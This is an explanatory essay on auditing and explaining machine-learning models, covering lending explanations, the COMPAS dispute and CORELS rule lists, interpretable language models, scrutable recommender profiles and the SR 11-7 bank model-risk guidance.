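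$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the data required. The paper also describes a method that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Auditing is therefore possible when the regions are large.

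To show how small regions can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which all the data lie on three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. An explanation that uses a straight boundary near a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in 81 with five features and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty.

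If λ is that small and the tolerance is 1%, the constants in the proof imply that 80,000 cases may not be enough with twenty features. With thirty features, the auditor may need more than two billion cases, which is more applicants than any lender has.

This is a worst-case result, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can still be auditable for tables of data with few features. A simple scorecard might pass such an audit. For complex models with many features, they conclude that groups of users can never verify explanations this way, and that verification requires an auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Even a successful check would show only that the explanations match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in some other way.

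The result does not contradict *XAudit*, where the auditor, unlike the consumer group, chooses the applications, knows that the model is linear and trusts the lender.

### Whether explanations reflect the model

An honest lender can also supply worthless explanations if its explanation method barely responds to changes in the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this problem using image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it cannot be showing what the original network learned.

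Two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, although their maps looked convincing. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

Later work made the failures less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier. But an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations cannot run either test, because one changes the model's weights and the other retrains it.

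Auditors have a harder time finding faults they have not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital tag added to X-rays of hands. Several explanation methods could reveal this reliance when the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it. Explanations of images without the tag did not reliably reveal the reliance. Feature attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

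Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three types of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty models if they did not know what signals to look for. Among those who did know, only one type worked, a method that measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user specifies.

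*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied with a different measure of whether an explanation method can detect unknown signals, and argued that some methods may be effective. Neither paper establishes how well a person could use those methods to find an unexpected fault in a lending model. *XAudit* avoids this problem because its auditor starts with a feature they already suspect.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging about the people who read explanations. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, paid online workers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and film reviews into positive and negative. Some workers saw plain text, and others saw three highlighted words that had influenced a model's prediction, without seeing the prediction itself. The researchers measured an "information transfer rate", the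 information a worker's labels carried about the correct labels, divided by the time taken. With the better of two highlighting methods, the rate rose from 0.165 to 0.197 bits per second on books and from 0.028 to 0.060 on film reviews.

Schmidt and Biessmann describe this as more than doubling "audit productivity", but the workers were labelling text, not looking for faults in a model. The film-review model was right about 87% of the time, so its hints were usually good. But workers who saw the better highlights on film reviews also came to share the model's mistakes. Their labels carried 0.072 bits per second about the model's predictions, more than they carried about the truth. Without highlights, the labels carried 0.020 bits per second about the predictions and 0.028 about the truth. An auditor influenced this way would be more likely to miss the model's errors.

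### When the lender and the auditor want different things

Several research teams have shown that a model's owner can produce misleading explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations can be a problem even without deliberate manipulation. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as when a developer debugging a model wants explanations that expose its faults, from adversarial ones, such as when a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

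The bank can do this without saying anything false. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Reasonable methods give different explanations, and the bank chooses the method and its settings. On German Credit, a public set of loan records with twenty features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. They also used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person, then tested them on a second model. Fewer than half worked on both, so the bank's choice of model also affects the explanations.

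Bordt and colleagues add that explanations are redundant for an examiner who can query the model. An examiner needs some query access to check whether the explanations relate to the decisions. With that access, the examiner could also submit a separate set of test cases and compare approval rates between groups directly. They advise examiners to do this and ignore the lender's explanations. *XAudit* shows that explanations can still reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but only if the lender is truthful, an assumption Bordt and colleagues doubt.

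*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), a study of consumer lending, shows that explanations can be useful even when the lender's and regulator's interests conflict, if the regulator decides what the explanations must cover. In the paper's analysis, the regulator cannot take in the whole model and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the lender's credit scores on a few variables. The regulator sets limits on this summary, and the lender builds whatever model it prefers within them. A summary that leaves out the variables behind a disparity therefore gives the regulator little control over that disparity.

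Blattner and colleagues tested this on credit bureau data, using a model with more than 500 features trained on over 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator used a generic summary, built from the variables that best described the scores overall, the gap fell to 0.9 points. With a summary built from the variables most closely related to differences between groups, the gap fell almost to zero. Requiring a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

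This is a good answer to the argument about incentives, but it concerns a different type of explanation. The regulator designs the summary, which describes the whole model and must be based on the scores the lender actually uses. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, provided the examiner designs and runs them. Both papers therefore count against relying on explanations the lender selects.

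Cryptography can remove some of the lender's freedom. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof that it ran an agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. For small neural networks trained on credit and income data, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Because the proof covers only the calculation, it would not expose a lender that had designed its model to yield misleading explanations, and it cannot make LIME's explanations more faithful to the model.

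Some newer proposals have the model's owner prove claims about the model to the auditor. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) argues that the owner should do most of the work, because the owner benefits from a favourable audit and may be able to reuse the work for later auditors. Its guarantees apply only if the owner fixes the model before the audit, so they do not cover a lender that changes its model after learning which cases the auditor will use. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the provider commits to a database, and the auditor retrieves entries through a protocol that hides which ones it is reading.

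## Recidivism scores: replacing an opaque model with a readable one

The auditors in the previous section had to work around a model they could not read. An organisation can avoid this problem by using a model simple enough for anyone to read. The best-known argument for using such models concerns recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

### The dispute over COMPAS

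COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that Kroll cites. They checked who was charged with new crimes within two years and found that wrong high-risk ratings were much more common for black people.

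Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed the finding of bias.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose police later arrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 30 of the 100 in another. A score rates 50 people in the first group as high-risk, and police arrest 30 of them. It rates 25 in the second group as high-risk, and police arrest 15 of them. A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups. But 20 of the 50 people in the first group who were not arrested had a high-risk rating (40%), compared with 10 of the 70 in the second (14%).

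Outsiders could calculate such rates but could not see how COMPAS produced its scores. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, instead of explaining ones they can't. She reasons that a separate explanation of a model can never be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a defendant who receives one can't tell whether it is right in their case.

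An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. If COMPAS had been a readable model, auditors could have settled the question by reading it, with no separate explanation to check against the model.

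Rudin adds that judges have to combine a score with facts it leaves out, and many may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. She also points out that long questionnaires lead to mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models must make worse predictions, particularly when the data has meaningful features such as age. In her experience, readability can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and significantly improve the predictions.

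She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule needs a reliable way to find a good readable model.

### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm for this purpose called CORELS. It produces a short list of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The table applies one of its lists for the Broward County data to two invented defendants. "Rearrest" here means a new charge within two years.

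| Rule | Man aged 19, no prior offences | Woman aged 34, three prior offences |
|---|---|---|
| If aged 18–20 and male, predict rearrest | **Fits: rearrest** | Does not fit |
| Else if aged 21–22 with 2–3 prior offences, predict rearrest | Not needed | Does not fit |
| Else if more than 3 prior offences, predict rearrest | Not needed | Does not fit |
| Else predict no rearrest | Not needed | **Fits: no rearrest** |

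Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of ProPublica's records and tested each list on people left out of its training data. Over ten rounds, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds. Always predicting "no rearrest" would have been right about 54% of the time.

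The man can work out his own counterfactual explanations from the list. If he were 21, or a woman, the prediction would be "no rearrest". An auditor can find out whether the model uses sex by reading just the first rule, whereas the lender's auditor might have needed 299 pairs of test applications.

A reader of the list can also ask whether the model needs to use sex. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list with comparable accuracy. This list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for people under 25 with two or three. It would predict no rearrest for the 19-year-old.

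### How CORELS searches for the best list

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. For the list above, λ was 0.005. An extra rule was therefore worth adding only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. The penalty keeps the list readable, and *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that it also limits overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new cases.

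In the Broward data, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, each made up of one or two facts. They can form about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 211 million of four. CORELS avoids checking them all by using a technique called branch and bound:

1. Build lists by adding one condition at a time. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the people it is the first to fit.
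2. For each partial list, add up the share of people its rules already misclassify and the penalty for those rules. Later rules cannot undo these mistakes, so no list that begins this way can have a lower R than this total.
3. If the total is no lower than the R of the best list found so far, discard the partial list and every list that begins with it.
4. Stop when there are no partial lists left to extend.

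Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, so R is 0.345. A two-rule partial list that already misclassifies 34% has a total of 0.35, so CORELS discards it, along with the 14,280 four-rule lists that begin with it. CORELS also drops rules that apply to too few people, and when several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, it keeps only the best order.

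According to Rudin, the search took less than a minute on the Broward data. When it finishes, CORELS can certify that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower R on the training data. The certificate does not cover new defendants or other kinds of readable model. But if the best list turned out much less accurate than a black box, a regulator would know that the conditions or the rule-list format caused the gap, not a poor search.

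### A readable rule can still be unfair

The CORELS lists do not use race, but they wrongly predict rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They claim that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it, but not that their own lists are fair.

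But reading the rules will not reveal bad data. The Broward records count charges, which depend on policing as well as on crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more prior offences on file and face more new charges. A rule based on prior offences will then look accurate, because the same bias affects the input and the outcome. An auditor would have to investigate how the records came about.

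R also gives the same weight to detaining someone who would not have reoffended as to releasing someone who would. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models do not account for some errors being more harmful than others, and that the models are not suitable for making policy.

### Where readability costs accuracy

On the Broward data, Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS, COMPAS and eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. This supports Rudin, but all the methods were wrong about a third of the time. These records may contain no further information that the complex methods could have used to predict better.

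COMPAS is also a weaker example for Rudin's argument than it first appears. She says that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if it were not proprietary. Publishing the formula might therefore have been enough to make the model readable, without replacing it.

Evidence from lending is less favourable to Rudin. Blattner and colleagues found that predictions got worse when the lender had to use a very simple model. Rudin could reply that a better readable model might exist, and that her weaker rule would make lenders look for one. But a short rule may not predict well enough, even when the data is a table of meaningful features.

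Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. One approach is a concept bottleneck model, which first scores concepts that people understand and then predicts the answer from those scores. A bird classifier might score "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" before naming the species. A user who sees that it has missed the webbed feet can correct that score and get a new answer, so the design offers scrutability as well as explanation.

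Rudin thinks some image models can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. But *Chat-CBM* (2025), a more recent paper on concept bottlenecks, describes the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as well known. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a concept bottleneck may discard useful information outside the chosen set of concepts.

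Some models keep their accuracy by using information that their concept labels don't describe. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that certain methods bypass the concept layer, which makes their explanations unfaithful. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) identify a subtler problem, which is that a component that predicts a concept may also carry other information. For example, the "webbed feet" score might be slightly higher whenever there is water in the background, and the classifier could use that difference to guess the species. An auditor reading the score would see only the "webbed feet" label. Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty for such extra information.

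### Language models built to be readable

Rudin's stronger rule would keep a large language model off the market only if a readable one performed as well. Researchers have tried to build readable language models by removing most of a network's connections or by making the network express its predictions through named concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied the first approach to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

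The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models with similar overall performance. The quotation mark circuit needed only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text.

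Gao and colleagues predicted a failure from their understanding of the circuit that counts nested brackets. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal. Long lists did cause the model to close brackets wrongly, and dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. An auditor who tested only ordinary inputs could easily have missed this weakness.

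Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the computing power required as problems.

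The circuits may also be unfaithful. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". By contrast, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one by one, far more than in dense models. Both findings could be true, since a weight can have a clear meaning even if the extracted circuit omits other parts that the model normally uses.

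Researchers have now built concept bottlenecks into larger models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues as an early attempt to build concepts into the core of a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The team trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used an automated system to label the text with more than 33,000 concepts.

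Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its activation into three parts:

activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are the labelled ones. The model learns the unknown concepts without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

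The sum would be exact even if the concepts were poor, because the residual makes up any difference. Known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, which is a more informative figure. But the unknown concepts have no human labels, so the readable share is smaller. The labels are also imperfect. Another language model rated how well each known concept's label matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

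The split also explains only the last step. An auditor could learn that a concept such as "medical advice" made a token more likely, but not how the billions of weights in earlier layers activated that concept.

Users can correct the model without retraining it by strengthening or suppressing a concept. After the main stage of training, this steering failed on many less common concepts, and roughly a third never activated however strongly the researchers steered them. Further training improved the results.

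A concept layer seems to reduce a model's capability much less than weight sparsity does. The layer takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, and found that the loss in performance did not grow with scale. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison cannot isolate how much readability reduces performance. All of them are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and it is unclear whether the loss would stay small at that level.

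## Recommender profiles that users can read and correct

Steerling-8B lets users correct a language model by strengthening or suppressing a named concept. Recommender researchers have worked for longer on letting users correct something smaller, the system's record of one person's tastes. Most recommenders store that record as a list of numbers learned from clicks and ratings. Someone who is tired of horror films cannot find "horror" in the list, and can only rate other films and hope that the numbers change. A scrutable recommender keeps the record in a form that the person can read and edit, and bases its recommendations on the edited version.

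### From tags to sentences

The simplest readable profile is a set of tags that the user can switch on or off, or give more or less weight. A film profile might be 50% drama, 30% comedy and 20% horror, and a user who sets horror to zero should see fewer horror films. But a long list of tags is hard to manage, and a short one leaves out tastes such as a liking for stories about redemption.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a short description in ordinary language instead. It divides the problem into two tasks. "Scrutable user model generation" means turning a person's ratings or other interactions, plus information about the items, into a summary of their preferences within a set length. "Scrutable NL-based recommendation" means ranking the available items using only that summary. A longer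 summary can hold more information but is harder for the user to check.

In one illustration by Radlinski and colleagues, a person has rated *The Hangover* badly, and the generated summary says that they dislike romantic comedies. The person corrects it to say that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies. *The Waterboy* then drops off the list of recommendations and *Roman Holiday* appears. The researchers presented this as a goal, and considered it an open problem to build a system that could do it with close to the best available accuracy.

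### How TEARS combines text and ratings

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2025), in *TEARS*, describe a system, first released in 2024, that puts the proposal into practice with one large change. They found that a summary alone loses too much information, so they combined it with a conventional recommender. TEARS works as follows:

1. A large language model reads up to 50 of the user's ratings, with titles and genres, and writes a summary of about 200 words. Its instructions tell it to leave out titles and ratings.
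2. A text encoder turns the summary into a list of numbers, z<sub>s</sub>.
3. A conventional model turns the ratings into another list of the same length, z<sub>r</sub>. This model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a user's history into a short list and predicts from it what else the user will like.
4. TEARS blends the two lists: z = αz<sub>s</sub> + (1 − α)z<sub>r</sub>.
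5. A decoder uses z to score every item in the catalogue.

The recommendations depend only on the text when α = 1 and only on the ratings when α = 0. Training uses α = 0.5, but the operator or the user can change it at any time afterwards.

Blending makes sense only if both encoders use the numbers in the same way. Each encoder produces an average μ and a spread σ for every position in its list, and training penalises the difference between them:

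$$\lVert\mu_s-\mu_r\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_s-\sigma_r\rVert^2$$

This penalty measures how far one distribution must move to match the other, a quantity from optimal transport theory. If the ratings encoder gives a horror fan an average of 2 in some position and the text encoder gives −1, that position adds 9 to the penalty. The ratings encoder stays fixed, so training moves the text encoder's output closer to the ratings encoder's. In a version of TEARS without the penalty, edits moved the recommendations only a little over half as far.

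### Accuracy against conventional models

Penaloza and colleagues tested TEARS on film ratings from MovieLens (6,037 users) and Netflix (9,978), and on book ratings from Goodbooks (9,980). The test users were not in the training data. The table gives NDCG@20, a score that is higher when items the user later rated four stars or more are nearer the top of 20 recommendations.

| Model | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
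|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, a simple linear model | 0.277 | 0.518 | 0.180 |
| RecVAE, a conventional VAE | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| TEARS with RecVAE, best blend | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |
| TEARS with RecVAE, text only (α = 1) | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| Text model trained without a VAE | 0.253 | 0.491 | 0.153 |

The best blend beat RecVAE on all three datasets, but only by small margins on two. The text-only setting, which is closest to the 2022 proposal, did worse than RecVAE on Netflix and Goodbooks. A user who wants recommendations based entirely on a profile they can read may therefore have to accept less accurate ones.

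*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *TEARS*, later reported less favourable results for TEARS on clothing, music and a larger set of films. TEARS scored below the VAEs it was built on in every case. On music, it scored 0.295 on a similar measure, compared with 0.384 for the VAE alone. The comparison fixed α at 0.5, whereas the original tests chose the best value for each model and dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

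### One edit from start to finish

One MovieLens user's summary described a taste for drama, romance and inspirational true stories, and a dislike of certain horror and animated films. Penaloza and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to identify the user's favourite and least favourite genres, which it gave as drama and horror, and then to rewrite the summary with the two reversed. The new version described a "profound affinity" for chilling stories and little interest in films about personal growth.

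TEARS encoded the new text and ranked the catalogue again. To measure the change, the researchers scored each genre from 0 to 1 by how much of the top 50 its films filled, giving more weight to higher places. Drama's score fell by 0.461 and horror's rose by 0.730, so horror must have started at 0.27 or lower and finished at 0.73 or higher.

Few users will want to reverse their tastes, and smaller edits had smaller effects. To promote *It's a Wonderful Life* for another user, GPT-4-turbo replaced a sentence about personal growth and comic misadventures with "Self-worth, community, sacrifice, redemption, family resonate well". The film moved from 259th place to 235th, too small a change for users to notice.

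Users can also change less by editing when α gives more weight to ratings. With RecVAE on MovieLens, reversing users' tastes raised the least favourite genre's score in the top 20 by an average of 0.391 when the system used only text, and by 0.150 with an even blend of text and ratings.

Language models made all of these edits, and Penaloza and colleagues left studies with real users to future work. Real users may write less tidily, or ask for things that the system cannot identify. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested other text-based film recommenders on 94 topics, from genres to content warnings such as "the dog dies". They measured how often a film with the topic ranked above a film without it. Asking for more of a topic raised this by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies changed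 almost nothing. The recommender often lacked the information needed to identify which films the request covered. When the researchers added that information to the film descriptions, the average reduction grew to 16.8 points.

One type of recommender ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled the profile. When a sentence was added to the profile saying the user did not want a topic, films on that topic rose by 4.7 points instead of falling. TEARS had a similar problem with short instructions such as "Less horror movies", because merely mentioning a genre promoted it. Its developers got round this by subtracting the numbers representing the text instead of adding them. Without that fix, an auditor who read only that the user disliked horror would wrongly expect fewer horror films.

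### Courses and songs

The Berkeley course recommender shows how hard it is to add scrutability to a neural network already built for another purpose. Pardos and colleagues trained it on 2.2 million enrolments by 108,033 students. It predicted about a third of the courses students took in the test semester, 47% better than listing the most popular courses in each major. Some of the 20 students who tried an early version asked for a way to express likes and dislikes, and for explanations of its suggestions.

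For likes and dislikes, the researchers used a second model that represents each course as a point in space, with courses that students take in similar contexts close together. A course's score is its distance from the disliked subject minus its distance from the liked one. For a student who likes Public Policy and dislikes Statistics, an economics course at a distance of 0.3 from Public Policy and 0.8 from Statistics would score 0.5. In one demonstration, these preferences brought courses on economic history and global inequality to the top of the economics list. Reversing them brought up mathematical economics and econometrics.

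This control works alongside the main network and does not correct what the network has inferred. Pardos and colleagues responded to the request for reasons with keywords drawn from the network's internal state. Students could not edit these keywords to check whether the suggestions depended on them, and the researchers left that kind of control to future work.

Öncel, Penaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Prototypical Network for Controllable Music Recommendation*, built an editable listener profile into the network from the start. Their system, APRON, describes a listener's taste as weights on 80 "prototypes", which are songs that people can listen to. Each prototype is the most played song with a given tag, and represents that tag, which may be for an era, genre, mood or type of instrumentation. APRON expresses every song in the listener's history as a mixture of prototypes and adds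 the mixtures together to get the weights. Training penalises any mismatch between these weights and the tags of the songs that APRON recommends.

APRON's accuracy score was 0.327 on a dataset of 40,940 songs, while five conventional models scored between 0.300 and 0.343. Setting a prototype's weight to zero reduced the corresponding tag's score in the top 20 by an average of 34%. In the only comparable conventional model, the same kind of removal had almost no effect. Labelled parts can thus be useless as controls unless training makes the output depend on them.

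### Correction as a test of faithfulness

These experiments are useful to an auditor because editing a description tests whether it is faithful. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues point out that a recommender could display a text summary without using it to choose recommendations. They therefore added or removed one attribute at a time in each summary and counted how many of the top recommendations had that attribute before and after. The count generally changed in the expected direction, though less for drama, a label on about half the films. Statements of dislike worked consistently only when the training summaries had also contained dislikes. Researchers can test language models similarly, by editing a description of an internal state and checking whether the output changes to match.

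If an edit has no effect, the auditor has good evidence that the description does not drive the recommendations. A system Meta now runs on Instagram and Facebook shows that a successful edit is harder to interpret. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system shows users a list of their inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. On average, 79.6% of the interests users added led to a matching video the same day.

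Some of those videos would have appeared without the edits. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the machinery that responds to additions reduced same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points, so the edits probably account for less than half of the 79.6%. Part of that machinery reserves places near the top of the feed for videos that match a new interest, so an edit would have an effect even if the displayed list had no influence on the rest of the feed. Guo and colleagues say that the list does not show the system's full internal state.

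A profile can also respond to edits while leaving out something that affects what users see. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) used simulated users to test the page where Google listed people's inferred interests. Removing interests from the page changed the ads, so the controls worked. But visits to websites about substance abuse also changed the ads, and the page did not show this.

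Corrections may not last, either. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts with identical viewing histories and then varied their behavior. Marking videos as "Not Interested" usually reduced an unwanted topic more than skipping them did. When accounts went back to watching such videos, the topic often came to dominate their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. TikTok could reasonably treat renewed watching as renewed interest. Meta's system instead stores explicit corrections separately, so that later inferences cannot override them.

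Even a complete and lasting profile describes only the user, not any other aims the operator may have. Suppose a video service ranks films by how well they match the profile, plus a bonus for films that it owns. Even if the profile were accurate and every edit worked, it would not reveal the bonus to the user. An auditor might detect the bonus by comparing how the service ranks its own films and other films that match a profile equally well, but would need results from many accounts or access to the ranking formula.

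Unequal treatment is just as hard to see from one profile. The researchers who tested Google's page also set the gender of some simulated users to male and others to female, and found statistically significant evidence of discrimination in the ads those users then saw. A woman checking her own page could have confirmed that Google had her gender right, but she could not have seen that men were getting different ads.

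## Bank model-risk rules and the explanation work they require

Someone who checks their own profile cannot see how a company treats everybody else. Bank supervisors have long dealt with a similar problem by making banks check their own models. The checkers work for the bank, so they can usually see the code, data and results that an outside auditor lacks.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

After the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. It defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition covers both simple scorecards and neural networks. The inputs can be human judgements, provided the output is a number.

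The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A bank could show influence by pointing to models it had changed because of a reviewer's findings.

Most of the challenge to a model comes from independent validation. The validators should not be the model's developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers can run some of the tests if an independent person reviews the work critically. The agencies did not want banks to rely on complaints from a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

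Developers have to document the model's theory, data, assumptions and limitations, so that validators have something to examine. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. If validators found serious faults, the bank was not to use the model except under tight restrictions.

### Validating one credit model

The bank in the earlier example uses a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. Under SR 11-7, validating this model has three main parts: evaluating its conceptual soundness, monitoring it in use, and comparing its estimates with outcomes. The table breaks these parts into steps.

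| Step | What the validator does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data review | Checks that the past borrowers in the data resemble current applicants | Records and tests |
| Conceptual soundness | Judges whether the choice of factors and their effects make sense | Explanation |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes inputs and watches the estimate | Tests, which give a partial explanation |
| Process verification | Checks the code, the incoming data and the log of changes | Records |
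| Benchmarking | Compares the estimates with another model's | Tests, then explanation if they differ |
| Review of overrides | Counts how often staff reverse the model's decisions, and asks why | Records |
| Back-testing | Compares estimated and actual defaults in a period not used to build the model | Tests, then explanation if they differ |

If the bank made 1,000 loans to people with an estimated 11% risk of default, it should expect about 110 defaults. The number should fall between about 91 and 129 in 95% of such groups if borrowers default independently, but the range is wider in practice because a recession makes many people default together. If 150 borrowers default, the validator knows that something is probably wrong without understanding the model.

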